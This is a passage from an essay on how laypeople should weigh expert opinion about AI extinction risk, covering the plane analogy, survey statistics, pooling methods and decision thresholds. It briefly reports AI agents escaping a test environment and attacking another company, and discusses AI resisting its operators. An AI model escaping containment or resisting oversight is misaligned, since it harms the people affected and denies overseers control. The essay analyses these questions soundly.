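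The public AI Incident Database is much less informative than NASA's confidential reports. It has collected more than 1,600 cases of harm or near harm, according to *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026). People submit the cases by hand, and most were already public. If an engineer at an AI developer quietly corrects a dangerous mistake, it is unlikely to appear in the database. Nobody can calculate an accident rate from these cases either, because nobody knows how many uses of AI went well.

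AI is a young industry, and aviation once had few of these safeguards too. The United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under a law of 1926, more than 20 years after the first powered flight. Much of what the industry learned afterwards came from crashes. According to Vivaero's *Flying is safe thanks to data and cooperation* (2025), civil aviation accidents have killed about 185,000 people. AI developers could learn from small accidents in the same way, and the Hugging Face investigation is an example. But this method can't work for extinction, the worst outcome, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

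### Trusting AI researchers as one trusts doctors

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni thought in 2016 that superintelligence was no threat, and he was still calm about it ten years later. Broad and Metz quote him in *AI could possibly end humanity* as saying that "we are very far away" from these dangers, and that he would worry far more about an escaped virus killing millions than about an escaped AI. A non-specialist might accept this as she would accept a medical specialist's assurance that a lump is harmless.

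The doctor can give that assurance because other doctors have removed thousands of similar lumps and recorded which were cancerous. Etzioni has no such record for AI far more capable than people, because nobody has built it. He is more like a chemist predicting the side effects of a drug that no laboratory has made yet. The chemist's opinion will be better informed than most people's, but a patient wouldn't take the drug based on that opinion alone.

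James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, gives Broad and Metz another reason for calm. He says people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, and gives the example that airlines seem more dangerous than cars although they are safer. Analysts can show that he is right about airlines by counting deaths. Without a similar count for AI, we can't tell from people's fear of new risks whether they fear AI too much or too little.

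Broad and Metz also use the comparison to criticise people who warn about AI. They write that many AI executives and researchers, unlike an airline scientist who assesses crash risks, believed in the danger before the technology had shown its power. This is a fair criticism, and another example of the selection problem. But several sceptics, including Etzioni, also settled on their view years before today's systems existed. Neither group is in the position of the airline scientist, who starts from data on crashes.

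Researchers' narrower reassurances deserve more trust. Suppose a team reports that a released model attempted a prohibited action in 3 of 10,000 trials under stated conditions, and an outside team repeats the test with a similar result. A non-specialist can trust that report for much the same reasons they can trust a drug trial, with the same caution about rare events and unusual users. Even Etzioni's claim can be partly checked this way. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July, which counts against any suggestion that AI systems can't escape, but they didn't kill anyone or come close to it.

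The comparison with doctors gives a non-specialist good reason to trust researchers about tests they have run, particularly if someone independent has repeated them, but no reason to accept a general assurance that future AI will be safe.

### The plane argument from 2023 to 2026

The opposite comparison became famous in March 2023, when Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers of their New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had warned of a 10 percent chance that it would crash and kill everyone. Yuval Noah Harari is a historian, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against the harms of technology. Harris and Raskin also used the comparison in their talks.

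As evidence, Harari and colleagues wrote that over 700 leading academics and researchers at AI companies "were asked in a survey" about the risk, and that half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or more. The survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), went to about 4,271 people, and 738 replied. People qualified by publishing at one of two machine-learning conferences, whether or not they worked for an AI company.

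Each question about extinction went to only some of those 738 people. The median answer was 5 percent on the general question, which asked about extinction or similar disempowerment from any advance in AI. It was 10 percent only on the version about people's inability to control AI, which about 160 people answered. Another question asked respondents to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example. The essay's "half" was therefore accurate for the question about control, nearly accurate for the looser question about long-run outcomes, and too high for the general question, which its wording most resembled.

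The claim changed as other people repeated it. In May 2023, Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* said Harris and Raskin had found the result among researchers "they spoke to". The column also left out disempowerment, so the 10 percent became a chance of extinction alone.

The survey evidence is now stronger than when Harris and Raskin first used it. In the December 2024 round, described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about half of respondents answered 10 percent or more across all versions of the question. The essay's "half" would therefore now be accurate for respondents, though not necessarily for AI researchers in general.

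In September 2026, after Hubinger's post, Axios offered a new version of the comparison, asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. This version relies on one insider's word, so it doesn't need a survey. It is also more accurate about timing, because Hubinger was worried mainly about systems that don't exist yet. A passenger who heard this warning might sensibly stay in her seat, because her plane is an older model, and still want someone to stop Boeing from building the next one.

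Its weakness is that the answer depends on which insider speaks. Besides Hubinger's figure, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, with no date, and a reported 70 percent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's figure assumes that governments don't regulate AI and companies don't slow down together. Insiders who think the risk is negligible have less reason to announce a number.

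### What the plane argument assumes

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The engineers' 10 percent can be treated like a crash rate.
2. The people who gave it built the plane.
3. They were estimating the chance that everyone on board would die.
4. The passenger can refuse to board.
5. She loses little by waiting for a safer plane.

If all five are true, she should obviously stay on the ground. For AI, each is at best partly true.

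Shendruk objects that the odds of dying in a plane crash come from more than 100 years of safety data, while the 10 percent for AI is "a hunch with a percent sign". Axios similarly suggests that AI researchers can use the figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The philosopher Carissa Véliz says in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that such predictions are guesses, not facts, and in her book she calls them "all over the place". In 2023, for example, nine forecasters gave a 30.5 percent chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, far above the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100.

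They are right that nobody has measured a 10 percent rate. But a passenger has no reason to feel better if the engineers explain that they meant "we don't know". Suppose the engineers think the design is probably sound but see a 20 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would bring down half of all flights. Her risk on the first flight is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent, the same as on a plane with a measured crash rate of 10 percent.

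The difference is what she can gain by waiting. If the measured rate really is 10 percent, test flights without passengers won't reduce it. If the 10 percent comes from doubt about a flaw, ten safe test flights almost remove the doubt, because a flawed plane would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten. Her risk on the eleventh flight would then be about 1 in 8,000. Uncertainty is therefore a better reason to delay than a known rate of the same size, provided that someone can run informative tests. Researchers can test today's AI models, but a more capable model might behave differently, so ten safe results would reassure them much less than ten safe flights would reassure the engineers.

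Most respondents to the AI Impacts surveys work in the field but, unlike engineers who built an aircraft, did not build the systems that worry them. The 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025, however, included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is good evidence that some of the builders are worried, but a severe risk can still be unlikely.

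The videos from Palisade Research are closer to the picture of engineers at the gate. However, SMARTmania reports that Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts, that members of safety teams are over-represented, and that it had released 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. Palisade acknowledges that the speakers aren't a representative sample.

Even AI developers know less about a possible disaster than aircraft engineers do. An aircraft engineer can calculate the load at which a wing will break. AI developers train a model on data instead of designing each part of its behaviour, so they often discover what it will do only by testing it.

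The survey question covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and some respondents' written comments mentioned other disasters, as Grace notes in the FAQ from AI Impacts. A plane whose passengers might all die is therefore an imperfect comparison for a world in which people survive but machines make every important decision. Most people would still want to avoid that world, so the mismatch is a reason to describe the danger accurately, not to ignore it.

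The comparison also ignores timing, since a flight lasts a few hours and the general survey question gave no date. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over 100 years, it would be about 0.1 percent a year, which would leave time to learn and change course. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent in a decade averages more than 1 percent a year, which would leave much less time.

A person can refuse to board a plane, but someone who never uses AI is as exposed to the risk of extinction from it as anyone else. Véliz notes that the people who carry most of the risk aren't the ones making the decisions, and she compares technology executives to the bankers of 2008, who gambled mostly with other people's welfare. Harari and colleagues similarly describe companies racing to put all of humanity on the plane.

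This makes "would you board?" the wrong question to ask an individual reader, but it strengthens the complaint behind the question. A passenger consents to a small risk by buying a ticket, and a patient can leave a drug trial at any time. People can refuse the risk from AI only together, through governments, and one country's refusal won't protect it if others continue. The researchers in the survey also don't agree that people should refuse. It would be very strange for engineers with similar concerns about a plane to want it to leave earlier, but about a third of the researchers wanted AI to develop faster, as many as wanted it to slow down.

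**What waiting costs.** A passenger who stays behind misses a meeting or a holiday. Slower AI development could delay new medicines and cheaper energy, and Harari and colleagues themselves accept that AI could help to defeat cancer. Suppose it would save five million lives a year once it was ready. There are about 8.2 billion people alive, so a year's delay would save more of them than it cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than

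5,000,000 / 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.06 percentage points

Lowering the risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent would be enough to justify a delay, even without counting future generations. But no delay could lower the risk by that much if it were already one in a million, and a delay would be useless if researchers learned nothing from it. The calculation shows that waiting can be worthwhile even when the risk is fairly low, but it doesn't show that the risk is high.

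Medicine provides a better comparison than aviation. Axios writes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 percent risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, but patients sometimes accept such risks from treatment. Some people with leukaemia choose a transplant of a donor's blood-forming cells, even though roughly one in ten may die from the procedure, because the disease would probably kill them without it. To justify taking a similar risk with AI, someone would have to show that humanity is in comparable danger without it. Broad and Metz cite the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of a one in 30 chance that a pandemic would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. Even removing that danger completely would not make up for adding a 10 percent risk from AI.

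### Who has to prove what

The plane argument fails as an estimate of the danger, because none of its premises justifies treating a survey answer as a crash rate. It still makes a good point about the burden of proof. An aircraft manufacturer must show that a catastrophic failure is extremely unlikely before its plane carries passengers, and a regulator who thinks the case is incomplete can refuse to certify the plane without proving that it will crash. Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market on the same grounds.

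In a rarely quoted passage of the same essay, Harari and colleagues wrote that drug companies can't sell new medicines without rigorous safety checks, so AI companies shouldn't be free to spread powerful systems faster than societies can absorb them. This comparison doesn't depend on a survey or its 10 percent figure. It would hold even if most researchers thought the risk was 1 percent, since regulators wouldn't license an airliner with that chance of crashing.

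An AI company could fairly argue that many of its current products, such as a program that summarises emails, don't need an airliner's safety case. Requiring a company to rule out extinction before selling a system makes more sense when the system's own developers think it could escape human control. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence matters more here than his 10 percent estimate, because a manufacturer that admitted having no plan for controlling its next aircraft would not get a certificate.

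## Deciding how far to defer and what to do

A regulator can withhold a certificate until the manufacturer has proved its case, but a voter or a patient usually has to decide using the expert opinion available now. Even someone who knows who the experts are, how they learn of their mistakes, why they agree and what they stand to gain must decide how far to defer to them, and what to do if they remain divided.

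### Replacing one's own judgement or weighing it

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks that once people have good grounds to treat someone as an authority, the authority's view should replace their own reasons. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* explains the idea with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority still knows she is in a hurry, but she stops without weighing that against the law.

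The main argument for this is about accuracy and comes from another philosopher, Joseph Raz. Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 percent of the time and a novice 70 percent, with independent errors. They will disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the expert will be right on 27 of those. A novice who follows her own opinion in a quarter of the disagreements will be right 85 percent of the time, while one who always defers will be right 90 percent of the time.

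Lackey objects that authorities sometimes say absurd things. Zagzebski considers a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and replies that the patient can stop treating him as an authority, because she is more certain that nobody should take so many pills. But the patient can reach that conclusion only by weighing his advice against what she already knows. Lackey adds that a novice would do better by deferring unless the expert's claim was highly doubtful than by always deferring. In the example above, a novice who caught one in five of the expert's mistakes, and never rejected a correct answer, would be right 92 percent of the time. If she also rejected four correct answers in every 100, she would be right only 88 percent of the time.

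Lackey would treat experts as advisers whose word is evidence, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses for both sides. An adviser should also be able to explain her view. In one of Lackey's cases, an oncologist tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer. She is relying on a competent colleague, who told her the diagnosis but gave her no details of the test results. She may know the diagnosis is right, but she can't answer the patient's questions about it.

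Weighing an expert's opinion against one's own lets a novice's bad judgement back in. Lackey herself gives the example of someone who knows she is poor at noticing sexism. If she weighs a perceptive colleague's opinion against her own impressions, those impressions may themselves be sexist. Lackey suggests judging advisers partly by how clearly they explain and how well they listen. Outsiders can easily observe these qualities, but a quack can also explain clearly and listen well.

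Whether a novice should defer completely or weigh what she is told probably depends on who is telling her. Worsnip thinks Lackey's objection has less force against a broad consensus, since it is hard to imagine most genuine experts agreeing on something plainly absurd, and true scientific claims can sound strange. When a broad consensus has passed the other checks, a novice does best to let it replace her own view on the technical question. She has more reason to weigh what a single expert tells her, and she has to weigh the claims when experts contradict each other.

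### Avoiding contrary material

Millar argues in *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity* that when scientists clearly agree, laypeople have a duty to avoid unnecessary exposure to articles and talks that contradict the consensus. Experts have no such duty, because they know enough to spot the mistakes.

Millar relies on research into how false statements affect people who know little about a subject. In one experiment, people estimated the level of scientific agreement on climate change more accurately after reading that 97 percent of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. When they then read that there was no consensus, the improvement disappeared. In another, people who read a statement three times in two weeks judged it probably or certainly true almost 70 percent of the time, even though researchers had warned them that the source was unreliable. Corrections tend to wear off, and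 one set of studies often found no detectable benefit after three days.

But a consensus is sometimes wrong, and people who avoid all dissent won't find out. A patient in 1970 who followed Millar's advice would have ignored anyone who blamed bacteria for ulcers. Worsnip cites John Stuart Mill's related argument that societies get closer to the truth when some people challenge accepted opinions. Millar can answer that experts can still read the dissenters, and that doctors needed to change their minds about ulcers before patients did. That answer works only if experts take dissent seriously, and a novice who never reads any dissent can't check whether they do. A reasonable compromise is to read specialists who state the strongest objection and then answer it, as CERN's reviewers did. Millar's rule doesn't apply to the chance of extinction from AI, because researchers have no consensus on it.

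### Levy's case against judging experts from outside

Levy thinks novices cannot reliably judge the experts' arguments or most of the usual evidence about the experts. He expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert also debates well. Novices have the same difficulty judging experts by their agreement, track records and interests, because in a long dispute each side has an answer ready.

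Climate change is his main example. People who reject the consensus call it groupthink and point out that many scientists depend on grants. To judge the charge of groupthink, a novice would need to know how much climate scientists ought to rely on one another, and the right amount differs from field to field. Credentials don't settle the matter either, since Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, sided with the doubters. William Happer, who denies that humans are changing the climate, is a physicist, but a novice can't easily dismiss him as an outsider because climate science uses a good deal of physics.

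Levy thinks people use these checks to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the people they honour, and someone who trusts a partisan broadcaster will trust its guests. He thinks the best remedy is to make reliable sources easier to recognise, much as regulators and trade associations once helped people buy goods safely from strangers.

Levy's argument is a serious challenge to anyone who hopes to choose between experts with a checklist. He is probably right about long disputes in which one side works to confuse the public. But as he says, disputes that outsiders can easily settle tend not to last, so the checks work worst on the ones that do. An investor in 2006 could find out that the agencies' figures came from years of mostly rising house prices, and a patient in 1987 could ask whether anyone had counted deaths. Both needed only a reason to be less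 confident in a particular claim, and the checks are better at providing that than at showing which side of a public dispute is right.

### An outsider works through the arguments

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has tried to do what Levy thinks novices can't. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be. He had worried more about climate change, and had put off reading about AI because he feared the moral responsibilities it might bring.

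Gowers sorts the arguments into layers. The bottom layer contains whatever people think of first, the next contains the common replies, the one above that contains replies to those, and so on. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist about AI. His main argument was that an AI would need wants to want to kill everyone, and that it wasn't clear AI had any. He now thinks he offered little more than bottom-layer arguments.

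Yann LeCun and safety researchers argue about whether an AI could resist its operators without wanting power. Their arguments belong to higher layers and lead to the question of whether methods that restrain today's systems will restrain much more capable ones, which nobody can answer by reading.

An outsider who works this way can drop arguments that specialists answered long ago, and notice when a confident speaker still uses one. She can also see when a reply answers only part of an objection. For example, Pinker complains that AI pessimists treat intelligence as a single quantity. He argues that any system is good at only some problems and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that a later model will at some point surpass people. This answers the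 point about quantity, but a reader who knows nothing about AI can see that the point about experiments needs a separate answer.

A non-specialist can't tell whether the latest reply is sound, and may side with whoever wrote the last thing she read. Capable outsiders can change their estimates a great deal. According to Shapira in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, the economist Noah Smith raised his tenfold. Gowers says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. Listeners told Katja Grace that her talk *Will AI end everything?* made them feel able to think about the question instead of deferring, and she wondered whether they were like people who see modern art and think their five-year-old could have made it.

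### Combining divided opinions

A novice who can't tell which expert is right may want to combine their answers. The commentator Richard Hanania notes that in the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the estimates at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 1, 10 and 25 percent. Suppose three experts give those figures.

Their mean is 12 percent and their median is 10. A third method converts each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the cube root:

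(1/99 × 1/9 × 1/3)^(1/3) ≈ 0.072

The geometric mean of the odds is 0.072 to 1, which is a probability of 0.072/1.072, or about 7 percent. The table shows how each method's result changes when one expert gives a more extreme answer.

| Method | 1, 10 and 25% | Lowest becomes one in a million | Highest becomes 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12% | 11.7% | 28.7% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7% | 0.3% | 13% |

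The mean is defensible when the novice thinks one of the three experts has the right account of the danger but doesn't know which. She then gives each account a one-in-three chance, and the rules of probability yield the mean. The median makes sense if she suspects that some people answered carelessly or exaggerated to make a point, though it ignores how worried the most worried experts are. The geometric mean of odds makes sense when the experts have considered much the same evidence and misjudged its strength by different factors, because an answer that triples the odds then cancels one that cuts them to a third. It is a poor choice if someone might have given a figure near zero without much thought.

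All three methods give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates. That answer can be wrong when experts have separate evidence. For example, if two doctors with independent evidence are each 80 percent sure of a diagnosis, their combined evidence can justify 94 percent confidence.

No method supplies knowledge that the experts lack. Averaging three people's guesses about how many coins are in a sealed box may cancel some of their errors, but if none of them knows anything about the box, the average is still a guess. Even an accurate figure may not help with the decision. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) retells how planners at a mainframe computer company carefully forecast the demand for computing power but never thought seriously about whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

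### Acting without settling the number

People can often agree on what to do about a danger without agreeing on its probability. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000, in any unit, and a measure that costs 5 would cut its probability by a tenth. If the probability without the measure is *p*, the expected saving is

*p* × 0.1 × 1,000 = 100*p*

The measure is worth its cost if 100*p* is more than 5, or when *p* is above 5 percent. In general, the threshold for *p* is the cost of the measure divided by the product of the loss and the fraction of the risk that the measure removes. The next table shows how the three experts would judge measures that are equally effective but differ in cost.

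| Cost | Pays if the probability exceeds | Expert at 1% | Expert at 10% | Expert at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 5% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 20% | No | No | Yes |
| 50 | 50% | No | No | No |

The experts' disagreement affects the decision only when their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. The choice of pooling method often doesn't affect it. At a cost of 5, all three combined figures are high enough to justify the measure, but at a cost of 8, the geometric mean of odds is too low to justify it.

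One of Hanania's readers commented that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for very similar policies. If a measure is worth taking only when the risk exceeds some threshold, this is true for thresholds below 2 percent or above 17, but not for a threshold of 5. The online essay *AI might kill everyone* puts the risk at a few percent and reports that a philosopher its author admires puts it at about 30. A commenter guessed that the chance of human extinction over the next ten years is about 1 in 10 million. The author and the philosopher could both support a measure with a threshold of 1 percent, and only the commenter would have grounds to object.

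The formula requires the probability of disaster without the measure, but forecasts often assume some precautions. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that governments will adopt strict rules, and that the risk of disaster is 1 percent with the rules and 20 percent without them. She will report an overall risk of 4.8 percent, but if a government dropped the rules because that figure was low, the risk would rise to 20 percent. Another of Hanania's readers made this point about optimistic forecasts of AI risk.

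The measure's effect is also uncertain. If the measure removes only a twentieth of the risk, the threshold doubles to 10 percent. People who have enforced similar laws may know more than AI researchers about how well a law would work.

### Burden of proof, reversible steps and better information

The threshold does not account for who bears the burden of the measure and who faces the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters most when a policy burdens some people more than others (*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, 2026 repost of a 2024 essay). For example, a government that restricts the open release of AI models has to justify the restriction to the people and companies that would have benefited from it being open.

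But the principle also applies to developers. A company that releases a dangerous system exposes people who never agreed to the risk, based on a belief about safety that they could reasonably reject. It seems fair to ask for more proof from whoever could do harm that is harder to undo, and from whoever can most easily get the evidence. That is usually the developer in the case of a new frontier model, and probably the government in the case of a ban on small research models.

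The standard also has to be achievable. Nobody can prove that a system will never contribute to extinction, but a developer can let outsiders test it. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that Anthropic refused to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute before release. When a company refuses an outside test, there is less reason to believe its claims about that model.

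When both delay and action could cause harm, there is a good case for starting with reversible steps. A government can end a pause, and a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Reversible steps still have drawbacks, as biologists found when strict rules on recombinant DNA stayed in place for years after the moratorium ended.

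It can also be worth paying to learn more. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 1 or 25 percent. The average is 13 percent, so without further information the measure that costs 5 is worth buying. But if the risk is 1 percent, buying it spends 5 to prevent an expected loss of 1, which wastes 4. A study that revealed the true risk would avoid this waste half the time, so it would be worth up to 2. If the measure cost 0.5, it would be worth buying at either risk, and the study would be worthless for this decision.

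Harford describes one attempt to get better information, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock in which AI systems forecast AI-caused losses of different sizes, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. The systems put the chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. Forecasts of smaller losses are more useful because people can check whether they come true. But smaller losses are evidence about larger ones only if the causes are similar, so break-ins that AI agents carry out without being told to would be more relevant to extinction than losses from AI-assisted fraud.

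### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The larger the possible loss, the lower the threshold, and this leads to absurd conclusions. Suppose a stranger says he will kill 10²⁰ people in another universe unless you give him five pounds. If you think there is even a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance that he is telling the truth, the expected number of deaths if you refuse is 100,000, so under the formula you should pay. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging.

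One reply is that he can make the number as large as he likes, so the chance that he is telling the truth should fall at least as fast as the number rises. Another is that you have no more reason to think paying him would prevent the deaths than cause them. A simpler policy is to ignore all probabilities below some limit, but a person who ignored every risk below one in a million could ignore 10,000 separate risks that together came to about 1 percent. None of these replies has satisfied everyone.

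The problem is no reason to dismiss estimates of 1 to 25 percent, since people insure their houses against much less likely events. It matters more when someone multiplies a vast loss by an unsupported estimate of a measure's effect. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. His arithmetic is right, but the 0.1 percent is a supposition. If the reduction were only one in a billion, the same calculation would still give eight lives, and someone could claim an effect that small for almost any project. A novice should therefore ask for evidence both that the danger is real and that the measure works.

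### The checks applied to climate change

For the claim that human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, the relevant experts are scientists who publish research on why the climate changes. A physicist such as Happer has some of the necessary skills, but a novice would need to check whether he has also worked with the evidence on recent warming.

Feedback on climate forecasts is slow, but people can now compare forecasts from the 1970s and 1980s with the temperatures that followed, and most of the forecasts were close. The forecasts also rest on theory that physicists can test in a laboratory, such as how carbon dioxide absorbs heat.

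Millar cites a survey in which about 85 percent of the relevant scientists who gave a view said that humans are changing the climate, and a review in which more than 95 percent of the papers that took a position agreed. Only the second figure reaches Peter Vickers's threshold of 95 percent. The variety of the evidence is more persuasive than either figure. Land thermometers, ship instruments and satellites all show warming, and no single mistake could easily explain all of these measurements.

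Both sides have interests, since researchers need grants and oil companies need customers. Levy cites a study of ExxonMobil's own projections as evidence that some doubters knowingly promoted a false story. The company's scientists had projected substantial warming, a result their employer would not have wanted.

A non-specialist should defer almost completely on this claim. She should let the consensus replace her own opinion, and not change her mind because of an article she can't assess. On sea levels in 2100, she should adopt the experts' range instead of a single figure. On whether to tax carbon, she should accept what specialists know about the effects and judge for herself whether they are worth the cost. She is still trusting the people who keep the temperature records, as Levy would point out, but they work for different institutions in rival countries, and it would be strange for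 all of them to make the same mistake.

### The checks applied to extinction from AI

No group is expert on the whole question of how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* repeats a complaint by Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, that most of the insiders who worry about AI know very little about the fields where they imagine the disaster starting.

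Specialists in other fields can help judge parts of a technical risk. Introducing a letter from 42 mathematicians who belong to Britain's science academy, Green writes that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is improving (*Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, 2026). Their colleague Terence Tao supported the letter but was ineligible to sign because he had worked with the AI industry. The signatories are therefore good witnesses to what AI can do in mathematics. But the letter also calls it "highly likely" that the systems are comparably strong in cybersecurity and in developing biological agents, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'*. The mathematicians are extrapolating there, and security specialists and biologists are better placed to judge.

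Researchers can check their predictions about how fast AI improves, but not about whether very capable AI would kill everyone. They disagree on how likely that is, and many have read the same arguments. Their interests are also mixed. TechCentral.ie points out that companies calling for more government responsibility also want a huge expansion of data centres, and it quotes Reuters on the largest AI companies' wish for less regulation. It also quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who says that more senior employees tend to be more worried. If he is right, senior staff worry despite the industry's public interest in light regulation, but confirming this would take an anonymous survey.

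The checks therefore support different degrees of deference on different claims.

| Claim | How far to defer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents have escaped a test and attacked another company | Almost completely | Outside investigators examined what happened |
| AI has improved very quickly at mathematics | Almost completely | Mathematicians can check the results themselves |
| Some people who build AI sincerely fear extinction | Largely | Several spoke against their own interests |
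| The chance of extinction by 2100 is about 10 percent | Slightly | No relevant track record, and competent researchers disagree widely |
| The benefits of AI are worth the risk | Not at all | A question of values for everyone who would bear the risk |

A novice who defers slightly on the fourth claim treats the experts' estimates as a reason not to assume that the risk is zero or that disaster is nearly certain, but she doesn't adopt any one figure. She can support measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were only 1 percent, such as outside testing and compulsory reports of serious incidents, if she thinks they would work. A long international halt would be far more burdensome. Whether it would be worthwhile depends on how large the risk is without it and how much of that risk it would remove, and nobody can yet supply either figure. She could reasonably support preparing for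 a halt, including work on how countries would verify one, before she decides whether to support the halt itself.
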